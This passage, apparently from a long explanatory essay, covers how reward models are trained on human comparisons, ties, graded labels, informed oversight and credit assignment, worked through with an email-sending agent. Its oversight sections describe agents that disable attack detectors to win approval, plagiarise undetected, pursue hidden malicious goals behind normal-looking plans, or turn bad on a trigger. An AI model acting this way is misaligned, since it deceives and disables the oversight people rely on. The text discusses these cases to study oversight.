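A gap of 2.2 with q = 1 and a gap of 22 with q = 10 both give a probability of 0.9. We can infer only the ratio of the gap to the noise q from the choices, so we can't recover the strength of preference without further information.

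Khorasani and colleagues use datasets in which annotators also marked how strongly they preferred a response. They turn each mark into a minimum gap and train a small network to estimate q for each prompt. They prove that a single comparison can never determine a prompt's q, and most prompts in their data have only one, so the network has to generalise across prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat one trained by the ordinary method in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by another model. This is weak evidence that the method separated confidence from strength, because the winning version also corrected for response length, and Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that their estimate of q equals the annotators' uncertainty.

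Kaufmann and colleagues infer strength of preference from how quickly people answer, since a fast choice often indicates a strong preference. Some people generally answer faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as those by the same annotator, and trains the model to give faster choices in each group larger score gaps. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. But speed would be a poor guide to the supervisor's view of the email, since they could hesitate because the two actions are nearly equal or because a lot depends on a reply they can't predict. It would be simpler to ask them for two numbers, the chance that sending turns out better and how much is at stake each way.

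### Ties and graded labels

The Bradley–Terry model does not include ties as an outcome. Rao and Kupper added them in 1967 by assuming that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. The probability that A wins is then σ(d − α), the probability that B wins is σ(−d − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In Davidson's 1970 version, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities.

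Both models need a setting for how often equally good options tie. If they tie half the time, α in Rao and Kupper's model is about 1.1. With a gap of 2.2, that model gives A a 75% chance of winning, B a 4% chance, and a 21% chance of a tie. Davidson's model gives 56%, 6% and 38%, which keeps the odds of A against B at nine to one, as in the original Bradley–Terry model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both on language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and labelled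 the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, the translations got worse. The same happened with summaries. With either of the models that allow ties, adding the tied pairs did not lower quality in this way, and the trained language models stayed closer to the starting policy for the same quality.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could distinguish ties from clear preferences in new translation pairs. Under Rao and Kupper's rule, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties. Training with ties and the matching model changed these figures to 75% and 72%. The model trained without ties tended to predict a near-certain win for one member of a tied pair, even though the two were almost equal by construction. The experiment is good evidence against forcing a choice between equal options. It is less relevant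 to a supervisor who can't judge the options, because an automatic score had already established that the tied options were close.

Graded labels are another way to avoid forced choices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Llama 3 team asked annotators for four levels of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead convert each level into a number between 0 and 1 and use it as z in the formula above. They suggest defining the levels for annotators, for example by telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

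Allowing ties reduces noise in the labels. Suppose 80% of people would choose response A over response B. With only two labels, one annotator in five will choose B, against the majority view. With a third label for ties, 60% of annotators could choose A and 40% a tie. If a tie counts as 0.5, the average label is still 0.8, but nobody has to choose B.

To test this, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to simulate annotators and trained two smaller reward models on its labels. The table gives the smaller models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs from outside the training data.

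| Labels available | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. The gain might be smaller with real annotators, because the simulation guarantees that the average label is right at every level of detail, and people who can say "slightly better" may overuse it. The labels also represent the share of people who prefer a response. Nine in ten people could prefer it, each only slightly, so a finer scale of this kind still doesn't measure how much the choice matters.

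In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the share of ties. When every pair was a tie, the reward models learned to score everything alike and did no better than chance. When a quarter to three quarters were ties, accuracy rose slightly on familiar data and changed in both directions on RewardBench. Ties mainly made the models less overconfident. Without ties, the Gemma model picked the right response 94% of the time but had an error of 6.48 on their measure, because it was nearly certain even where the simulated annotators would have disagreed. Predicting 50% for every pair would give an error of 0.69. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the Gemma model's error fell to 0.60.

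*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by how strongly the annotator preferred the response, without setting a larger target gap. This raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Tripling a comparison's weight has the same effect as including it three times, so when a strong preference conflicts with weaker ones, the model mostly learns the strong one.

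### A tie or a blank

A true tie contains information. For example, a tie between a long email and a short one with the same content is evidence that length doesn't matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds training pairs of equally good responses that differ in an irrelevant feature, so that the model learns to ignore it. The method picks the pairs that the current model scores furthest apart, and a small set chosen this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random set.

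Entering a tie out of ignorance carries the same danger. Training would teach the model that whatever separates sending from holding is irrelevant, when the supervisor only meant that they didn't know its effect. Selecting the ties that the model considered least likely would make matters worse, since a false tie does the most damage where the model had correctly learned a large difference.

Leaving out doubtful comparisons can even improve training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled comparisons for a larger one. Training on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, against 66.7% with all its labels and 65.7% with human labels. Accuracy fell steadily as less confident labels were added. The small model had to choose a winner in every pair, so its doubtful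 labels were forced guesses, not ties, and the result is compatible with the benefits Liu and colleagues found from keeping ties.

But selecting by confidence is a poor rule for a supervisor who worries about rare disasters, because an action with a 45% chance of ruining the business would drop out of the data as too uncertain to label.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) comes close to what the supervisor needs by letting annotators choose response A, response B, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". A tie means that both responses are equally good by the stated criterion, so annotators don't have to force a preference. But the last option still combines two states, because an annotator who can see that both responses are wrong has judged them. The difference matters for an agent's steps because if two possible emails are both bad, the agent should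 learn to write neither.

### Options that are not tied

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether two options are exactly tied. Suppose the supplier's owner is an old friend, and the supervisor has to choose between an email that would save €500 and staying silent, which would spare the friend some embarrassment. The supervisor can't say which is better. Now suppose the email would save €510. If the options had been tied, the extra €10 would make the email the better choice. If the supervisor still can't choose, the options are incomparable rather than tied, at least for now.

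The test also works on ignorance about facts. When the chance of a good reply lay somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, sending was worth between −0.45 and 4.95, and holding was worth 1.8. A bonus of 0.1 for sending moves the range to between −0.35 and 5.05, which still contains 1.8. The bonus would have to be more than 2.25 for sending to be better at every chance the supervisor considers possible, and the size of that bonus measures how far they are from a tie.

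Recording incomparable options as ties distorts what the model learns about the comparisons the supervisor is sure of. Suppose the supervisor enters 0.5 for the €500 email against silence, 0.5 for the €510 email against silence, and 0.9 for the €510 email against the €500 one. The first two labels imply that both emails have the same score as silence, and so as each other. The third implies a gap of 2.2 between them. The Bradley–Terry model fits the three labels best with a gap of about 1.15, so it predicts that people would prefer the larger saving only 76% of the time. If the supervisor leaves out the two comparisons with silence, the model can learn the full gap.

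The supervisor could instead make such preferences complete by assigning a probability and a value to each possible outcome and comparing the steps by their probability-weighted averages. The main argument for this is that the agent will either send the email or stay silent, even if the supervisor declines to compare the two.

Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent to waste money. Suppose it plans to send the €510 email, switches to silence, and then switches to the €500 email. The supervisor accepts each switch because neither option is better than the other, but the agent has lost €10 for nothing. The agent could avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already given up. But a supervisor who rates steps separately would enforce that rule only if they remembered the earlier plan while rating the second switch.

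One objection to completing the preferences is that the resulting number may depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose the supervisor thinks it equally likely that the friendship is worth half as much as the discount or twice as much. Measured in discounts, the friendship is worth (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 on average, which is more than one discount, so the agent should stay silent. Measured in friendships, the discount is worth either 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25, so the agent should send the email. Both calculations apply the expected-value rule correctly, but they disagree because the supervisor has no fixed unit for comparing the two values and the rule does not supply one.

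Uncertainty about facts doesn't cause this problem, as long as all the outcomes have values on a common scale. If the supervisor knows what a discount and a quarrel are worth and is unsure only how the supplier will reply, they can reasonably enter an average, even though it depends on the probabilities they assign. If they don't know how to weigh money against friendship, an average would be falsely precise, and it is more honest to leave a blank. The supervisor can also replace a blank with a comparison later, whereas a tie already in the data has started to shape the agent. In the meantime, the agent's behavior will depend on its starting policy and its other training.

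### Strong preferences under uncertainty

A supervisor can know very little about the odds and still have good reason for a strong preference. Suppose the agent could free disk space by deleting the only copy of some old order records. This is worth 1 if nobody needs them again and −1,000 if somebody does. If the chance that somebody will need them is p, deletion has an expected value of 1 − 1,001p, which is negative whenever p is above about 0.1%.

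Suppose the supervisor can estimate only that p is between 0.2% and 5%, a 25-fold range. Deletion is then worth between about −1 and −49. All of these values are negative, so the supervisor can reject deletion without settling on a probability. If they want a single number, treating all probabilities in that range as equally likely gives about −25. The supervisor does need some upper or lower limit on p, and may not have one for an action whose rationale they cannot follow.

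Unequal stakes can also favour acting, even when the action is very unlikely to be needed. Warning a customer that a delivery may be late has a value of −1 if the delivery arrives on time and 200 if it is late. With a 5% chance of a delay, the expected value of the warning is 0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 1 = 9.05.

Irreversible actions call for a strong preference even when gains and losses are the same size. In the volatile supplier example, the email is worth +10 or −10. Suppose the supervisor will find out tomorrow which it is, and waiting a day reduces the value by 1. If p is now the chance that the email is worth +10, sending it today is worth 20p − 10, while waiting and then deciding is worth 10p − 1. Waiting is better for any p below 0.9, and at even odds it is better by 4.

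If the agent could withdraw a sent email before it did any harm, this advantage would disappear. Sending today would be worth 10p, because the agent could undo a mistake, and waiting would only lower that value by delaying the email.

To record the preference for waiting in a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are on the same scale as these values, the supervisor has to enter a label of 0.98, which produces a score gap of 4. Yet there is a 50% chance that sending today would have turned out better by 1, the value lost by waiting. A supervisor who used the label to report their confidence that waiting would turn out better would have entered 0.5.

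## Actions the supervisor does not understand

In the examples so far, the agent knew no more than the supervisor about an action's consequences. But an agent that has handled thousands of messages may have learned things about suppliers that its supervisor hasn't.

Suppose the agent now proposes to send its discount request to the supplier's warehouse manager instead of the sales office, and the supervisor can't see why. The agent has done this 20 times before, and the bookkeeping software recorded a discount 17 times. Perhaps the warehouse manager can grant credits for late deliveries, and the agent has found a better way to ask. Or perhaps the manager grants provisional credits that the supplier's accounts department usually cancels a month later, in statements the supervisor never reads. Both explanations fit the record, but the agent may have learned from the correspondence which is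 right.

### Dai's question and Christiano's answers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano in the comments under his essay *Thoughts on reward engineering* why the overseer shouldn't just give an action a low approval rating if it can't understand the rationale. Dai accepted that this would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but he expected to raise that level later through amplification, in which the overseer gets help from the agents trained so far. Alternatively, the agent could output an explanation with each action as a hint for the overseer.

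Christiano replied with the example of an action X that works well in practice for reasons that are hard to discover. He thought regularities of this kind might be very important to how people behave intelligently. An overseer who approves only actions they understand can never let the agent do X. Amplification might not help until the agent is much more capable, and by then there will be more sophisticated actions that work for reasons even that agent can't understand.

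He also saw two problems with explanations. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint to see why an action is bad, so someone would have to argue against the action, and whether such debates work is an open question. Second, an agent can know things from complicated regularities in its training data, which a hint may not convey.

Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve of X on the grounds that it visibly works, since the agent could explain that X has gone well before and the overseer could check. Christiano answered that if the overseer accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why an action that looked good wasn't. He also doubted that an overseer could accept only the actions they understand, because any action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

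Christiano's example was an agent that defends a computer network. Its owner gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack. The agent searches for actions that will make the owner believe there was none, and finds that it can disable the mechanisms that detect attacks. Watching everything the agent does may not help, because a sequence of bits can look harmless and still cause a lot of trouble.

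This example confused Dai because he had assumed an overseer like Hugh, who approves only of actions whose good consequences he can foresee himself. Such an overseer would not reward an agent merely because no attack had appeared. Christiano explained that he was making separate objections to different proposals. Hugh's strict standard makes the agent uncompetitive by giving it no motive to use knowledge that Hugh lacks. The obvious remedy, rewarding good results or persuasive explanations, can make the agent unsafe. Even if the agent could explain itself, Christiano did not think that rewarding it for convincing the overseer would necessarily produce the right behaviour.

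Christiano raised an intermediate case, in which an overseer expects X to go well because similar actions have gone well in the past. This is a forecast, so it satisfies Hugh's standard, and Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out. But it brings back the danger of rewarding results, even if the overseer never waits to see how the present action turns out.

Dai objected that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try various defences, happen on one that makes the detector miss attacks, and then use it more and more. This can happen without an AI agent, but more searching makes it more likely. If one defence in a thousand fools the detector, a person who tries ten has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Christiano had said earlier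 in the discussion that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search.

### Four ratings for one email

The supervisor can rate the email to the warehouse manager in four ways. As before, an email with a chance p of winning the discount is worth 13.5p − 4.5, an ordinary email to the sales office is worth 3.6, and holding the draft is worth 1.8. If the warehouse credits are real, p is 17/20 and the email to the warehouse manager is worth about 7.0. If the supplier cancelled 12 of the 17 credits, and each cancellation did as much damage as a quarrel, p is 5/20 and the email is worth about −1.1.

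| Rule | Rating if the credits are real | Rating if most are cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the unknown low | 0 | 0 |
| Rate it neutral | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rate it by track record | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Find out what the agent knows first | 7.0 | −1.1 |

A low rating trains the agent to write to the sales office. This is the right lesson if the credits are false, but if they are real, the supervisor loses 3.4 on every email. The agent may also learn to prefer familiar-looking actions in general.

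In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, who worked on MONA, made a good argument for low ratings as a default when the agent's training is myopic. An agent can often get an undeserved reward only by preparing for it several steps ahead. Under myopic training, each preparatory step needs its own approval. If the overseer doesn't understand how the plan works, by default they have no reason to approve of those steps.

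But low ratings for confusing actions don't stop an agent whose bad plans look ordinary. Another participant in the discussion with Dai imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious goal but also look good to the overseer and have a normal explanation. Dai replied that further training should favour a similar agent that cares more about looking good and less about the malicious goal. The other participant agreed in theory, but pointed out that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best possible agent. Dai worried instead that training too hard for approval would reliably find faults in how the overseer evaluates actions.

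A neutral rating stops being neutral when the agent's average rating changes. The warehouse email's rating of 2.7 in the table is halfway between the ratings for sending the ordinary email and holding the draft. If the agent starts by choosing each of its three actions a third of the time, its average rating is also 2.7, so the warehouse email is neither encouraged nor discouraged. If training then shifts the agent to sending the ordinary email 80% of the time and taking each of the other actions 10% of the time, its average rating rises to 3.33. The 2.7 is now 0.63 below average and discourages the warehouse email. To avoid influencing the agent's choice, the supervisor would have to leave the rating blank.

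Rating by track record teaches the agent to do whatever has led to recorded discounts. The agent can therefore use what it has learned about warehouse managers, even though nobody can explain it. But training reinforces a cancelled discount just as strongly as a real one, even if the agent intends no deception. A longer record wouldn't help, because after 2,000 emails the supervisor would know the rate of recorded discounts very precisely but still wouldn't know how many the supplier had cancelled.

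The supervisor could also use the expected-value rule. If they think the two explanations are equally likely, the warehouse email is worth about 2.9 on average, which is less than the ordinary email. They should prefer the warehouse email only if they are at least 58% confident that the credits are real. If they could first find out whether the credits are real, they would choose the warehouse email if so and the ordinary email if not, for an average value of about 5.3. Finding out is therefore worth up to 1.7 per email.

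### Informed oversight

Christiano used the term informed oversight for cases where the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. For the warehouse email, the overseer would need to find out whether the agent has learned anything that distinguishes real credits from provisional ones. In the network example, the agent chose its action because the action disables the detector. An informed overseer would know this and rate the action badly, no matter how quiet the network looked afterwards.

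A supervisor who is more intelligent than the agent can still misjudge its actions. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summary of Christiano's work describes an agent that has to write original literature but plagiarises a book. The supervisor may miss the plagiarism because they can't search every book, while the agent knows which one it copied.

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the condition formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A and has a utility function U, which measures how good each of A's actions really is. If A takes action y, B gives it the reward B(y). A has the right incentive if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict whether B's estimate is too high or too low. If the agent can tell that the credits are provisional, it can predict that the 7.0 is too high, so the supervisor who goes by the bookkeeping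 record fails this condition.

In Christiano's later version, the overseer gives each action a reward equal to its expected utility according to the overseer's own beliefs. An agent that always chooses the action with the higher reward will choose a₁ over a₂ only if the overseer believes a₁ is better. If we have reason to trust the overseer's beliefs over both the agent's and our own, we should then believe that the agent chose correctly.

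The argument depends on that trust being justified. As the Alignment Newsletter points out, Christiano's definition doesn't rule out an overseer whose arguments are convincing but invalid. The argument also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in training. An agent could behave well until someone factors a particular very large number, and then behave badly. An overseer who knows everything the agent currently knows might still miss this, since the agent itself may not know that it will behave differently later.

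Informed oversight is a condition that a training method has to meet, and it doesn't specify how the supervisor should find out what the agent knows. Christiano considered setting the agent's reward to the supervisor's evaluation of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation can lower the evaluation. If the supervisor would rate the warehouse email 7.0 on its record and −1.1 after hearing about the cancellations, explaining them raises the agent's reward only if the bonus for the explanation is more than 8.1. A bonus of 9 would be enough, but the bad email would then earn 7.9 in total. The ordinary email would need a bonus of more than 4.3 to earn more than that, even though it needs little explanation.

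Cost also limits how many actions a supervisor can investigate. Christiano suggested that an overseer who costs ten times as much to run as the agent would be affordable if they evaluated fewer than one in ten of its actions. A supervisor could investigate only actions like the warehouse email, but they would first have to notice that those actions needed investigating.

### Caution as a formula

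A developer can formalize the rule of rating the unknown low by training several reward models on the same human judgments, each from a different random starting point, and scoring each action by the lowest of their estimates. The models tend to agree on familiar actions and disagree on unusual ones, so their disagreement is a rough measure of how unfamiliar an action is.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
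|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the warehouse | 9 | 7 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Email the sales office | 4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Hold the draft | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The warehouse email has the highest average, but the ordinary email has the highest minimum. A milder rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

score = average − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. It is about 32.7 for the warehouse email and 0.09 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary email scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.012. The developer has to choose λ, which sets how much a possible gain counts against an unexplained risk.

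Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Overoptimisation occurs when a language model's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. The researchers measured real quality with a large reward model instead of human judges, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels. In one test, a language model wrote many answers to each question and the smaller models picked the best. Cautious scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the chosen answers by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, cautious scoring combined with a small penalty for departing from the starting policy prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

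Caution had no downside in this experiment because the high scores it rejected were mostly mistakes. The large model was also right by definition, so the experiment couldn't include a good answer that the judge failed to understand. Caution should do the most harm on those answers.

Cautious scoring also fails when all the models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that, for this reason, ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If all three of the supervisor's models had learned from the bookkeeping record, they might have scored the warehouse email 7.1, 7.0 and 6.8. The warehouse email's lowest score would then be well above the ordinary email's, whether or not the credits were real.

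Inverse reward design applies caution to a different kind of ignorance, about what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind, and the method treats what they wrote as evidence of their goals in those situations only. Let w̃ be the reward function they wrote and w a reward function they might really have meant. Then

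P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × R(w, w̃))

Here P(w) is how plausible the goal w was beforehand, and R(w, w̃) is the return, measured by w, of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produces in the environment the designer had in mind. We set the constant β higher the better we think designers are at choosing rewards. A goal w is therefore plausible if the written reward would have produced behaviour with a high return under w in that environment.

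In the researchers' example, a designer who hasn't thought of lava writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later encounters lava. Every value the designer could have put on lava fits the written reward equally well, because the environment they imagined had no lava. A cautious robot samples plausible reward functions and chooses the route whose worst return across the sample is highest.

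Suppose each step adds −1 to the robot's score, and each square of lava might add anything from −20 to +1. A five-step route across two squares of lava then has a worst case of −45, while a nine-step detour without lava always scores −9, so the robot takes the detour. If the lava turns out to be harmless, the robot has scored 4 less than it would have on the shorter route.

The cautious robot would treat a puddle the same way if its designer had never thought of puddles. Similarly, a supervisor who defined success with sales offices in mind gave no evidence about warehouse managers, so a worst-case rule would reject them and every other new kind of recipient. How much the agent can still do depends on which reward functions count as plausible, so someone has to rule out the more far-fetched harms.

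### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would almost never have considered playing. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

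A supervisor who rated moves by expert opinion would have trained AlphaGo not to play move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Arthur, Christiano's hypothetical agent, would not have played it either, since he chooses the moves that his overseer, Hugh, thinks are good. Scoring moves cautiously with several reward models wouldn't have helped, because models trained on expert judgments would probably all have given the move a low score.

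AlphaGo could find the move because it had also learned from the results of games against itself. In effect, DeepMind rated moves by their track record. Rating the warehouse email this way would be much riskier, because a recorded discount can turn out not to be a discount. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and no move can make a loss look like a win.

Move 37 is also famous partly because it worked. In the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo played several moves that baffled the commentators just as much but were bad. A supervisor who marked down every strange move would have been wrong in the second game and right in the fourth. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after 180 moves, and the result alone doesn't show which of its moves caused the loss.

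## Who traces the consequences: credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier step contributed to a later outcome. A lost game of Go and a supplier's reply both pose this problem, because each comes after many steps that may or may not have mattered. The supervisor can trace the consequences in advance, trace them afterwards, or leave the tracing to the training algorithm.

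In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo used the example of an agent that sends an email to argue against myopic training. Under myopic training, he wrote, the supervisor has to work out at the time whether the email is good. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can enter 0, which is harmless with reward feedback, and wait for the reply. They then give a high or low reward, which the algorithm credits to the decision to send the email. The agent is therefore trained on the email's medium-term consequences, although the supervisor never had to predict them. Ngo concluded that myopic training would produce less competitive agents.

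Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter summary of Christiano's work, replied that the comparison gave the two supervisors different information. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use rewards until the episode ends, so a supervisor could wait until then to give approval. Ngo agreed that this would ease his concern, though it would also leave training more open to manipulation.

Shah's answer removes the deadline, but the supervisor still has to decide what each step deserves. If the agent took 50 steps before the reply came, a supervisor who gives approval in hindsight has to rate all 50, whereas under ordinary training they enter one number.

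Shah thought the main disagreement was instead about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. He thought they usually can. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they predict the outcomes first. He was also assuming a supervisor more intelligent than the agent. A supervisor can reject a rude email without predicting its effects, but they can't use a habit or rule of thumb to judge whether this particular supplier minds being asked for a discount.

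### How the reply reaches the email

For a task with several steps, the policy-gradient update becomes

Σ A_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

averaged over many episodes. Here a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the state, and A_t is the credit for that step. As *GraphHCA* (2026) points out, the formula needs a credit for every step, while the final reward reveals only whether the task succeeded.

The simplest choice for A_t is the return from that step onwards. Suppose the agent looks up the delivery date, opens an unrelated newsletter, sends the email and reads the reply. With γ = 0.9, the steps get these returns:

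| Step | Rating | Return after a discount | Return after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the delivery date | 0 | 7.29 | −3.65 |
| Open the newsletter | 0 | 8.1 | −4.05 |
| Send the email | 0 | 9 | −4.5 |
| Read the reply | 10 or −5 | 10 | −5 |

Discounting gives later steps more credit, so opening the newsletter gets more than looking up the delivery date. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how training then wrongly reinforces redundant steps in successful episodes and suppresses useful steps in failed ones.

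Both errors shrink as episodes accumulate. When the agent sent half of its emails and held the other half, the average return in that state was 2.7. Subtracting this average leaves 9 − 2.7 = 6.3 for sending an email that wins a discount, and −4.5 − 2.7 = −7.2 for one that starts a quarrel. With six discounts in ten,

0.6 × 6.3 + 0.4 × (−7.2) = 0.9

which is the advantage of sending. The supervisor entered only 10s and −5s and never had to know the six-in-ten figure. Opening the newsletter averages out to zero, since episodes with and without it go equally well.

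Many algorithms speed this up with a value function, also called a critic. This is a second model that learns to predict the return from each state. If V is its prediction, the credit for a step is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Once the critic is accurate, it predicts 2.7 before the agent decides and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 after the agent has sent the email. Sending the email therefore scores 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2.7 = 0.9 that same evening, whatever the supplier replies. Training then uses the reply to correct the critic. A discount is 6 better than the predicted 4, and a quarrel is 9 worse.

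The critic takes time to reach this point. Suppose it starts by predicting 0 everywhere and each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way to its target. The first discount raises the prediction for "email sent" from 0 to 1. Sending gets its first credit in the second episode. That credit is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it raises the prediction for the state before sending to 0.09. The step before sending gets its first credit, of about 0.08, in the third episode.

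Algorithms can also mix the two approaches by adding later surprises to a step's credit, each shrunk by a further factor of γλ. With λ = 0, sending gets a credit of 0.9. With λ = 1, it gets 0.9 plus the discounted later surprise, 0.9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3, which equals the return minus the average. Raising λ makes the credit depend less on the critic's predictions and more on the luck of a single reply.

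The critic has to make the same forecast as a supervisor who approves steps, and its forecasts can be just as poor. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested critics on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product matching a description. They stopped the agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions and, from each one, played the task to the end several times. Then they compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the results. The further a decision was from the end of the task, the less often the critic ranked a pair of actions correctly, and for the most distant decisions it did little better than chance.

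Liu and colleagues add a second prediction, the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task, and credit each step with the change in that probability. They multiply this credit by a measure of the prediction's current reliability. If the prediction is no better than guessing the average success rate, the multiplier is 0 and training falls back on the ordinary critic. Their method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

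### What waiting costs

Suppose an episode has T steps, and at each step the agent picks one of two actions at random. One adds 1 to the final score and the other subtracts 1. The supervisor sees only the final score.

To find out which action is better at step 7, training can compare the average score of episodes that used one with the average score of those that used the other. The true difference is 2. But each of the other T − 1 steps adds an independent ±1, which has a variance of 1, so the noise around the effect of step 7 has a variance of T − 1. After n episodes, half with each action, the standard error of the difference is

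2√((T − 1)/n)

The true difference is twice the standard error when n = 4(T − 1), which is 36 episodes for a 10-step task and 396 for a 100-step task. Training can use the same episodes to learn about every step, so the total number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to T.

A supervisor who rates step 7 directly avoids the noise from the other steps, so even a very rough rating can be a better guide to that step than the final score. With 100 steps, the rating remains better until the standard deviation of the supervisor's errors reaches almost 10, about ten times the effect of the step itself.

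This calculation assumes that the supervisor's errors cancel out. A supervisor who always overrates flattering emails will still overrate them after 10,000 ratings, whereas the noise that other steps add to outcomes averages out over many episodes. Waiting for outcomes requires a lot of data when episodes are long, but it can correct a bias that more step ratings would only repeat.

### Good steps in failed episodes

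Most developers of language-model agents accept this drawback. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls an outcome reward spread over the whole episode "the workhorse". In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times. Every step of an attempt gets the same credit, based on how far that attempt's reward is above or below the group's average.

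A survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty. Often the correct steps come before the error instead. *InT* (2026) examined failed attempts at reasoning problems and found that more than 60% of the first errors came after the fiftieth step. In each of those attempts, GRPO would penalise at least 50 steps that contained no error.

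Together, these penalties can train a model to behave in ways nobody intended. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies language models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. During training with a multi-turn version of GRPO, accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model called its tools about as often as before, but more of the calls failed.

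The cause is easiest to see with two attempts at one problem. The correct attempt has two turns, one of which calls a tool. The wrong attempt has four turns, three of which call tools. The rewards are 1 and 0. This version of GRPO counts each attempt's reward once per turn, so the average is 2/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.471. Each turn of the correct attempt gets a credit of 1.414 and each turn of the wrong one −0.707. Across all six turns these cancel out. But if every tool call is equally long, the tool calls get

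1.414 − 3 × 0.707 = −0.707

Training would discourage these tool calls overall, even if all four had worked and the wrong attempt had failed because of a later reasoning error. The total is negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool text per turn than correct ones. They often do, because models tend to retry failed calls, and training penalises those retries too.

One part of the proposed remedy raises the credit of every tool call in the group equally, by enough to bring their average up to zero. In the example, the increase is 0.177, so each call gets either 1.591 or −0.530. The full method also compares attempts with and without tools, and retrains the model on tool calls from earlier correct attempts. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 39.9% to 43.5% for one with 3 billion. Without the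 credit adjustment, the smaller model reached 30.3%.

The first part keeps training from discouraging tool use in general, but it can't identify which calls were useful. A call that worked perfectly in the wrong attempt still gets −0.530.

### From human step labels to automatic ones

Researchers first addressed this problem by paying people to rate steps. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used primary-school mathematics problems to compare feedback on final answers with feedback on steps. Models rewarded only for correct final answers got about as many answers wrong as models trained on human feedback about steps, and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning also required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. The team's best results lowered the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning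 from 14.0% to 3.4%.

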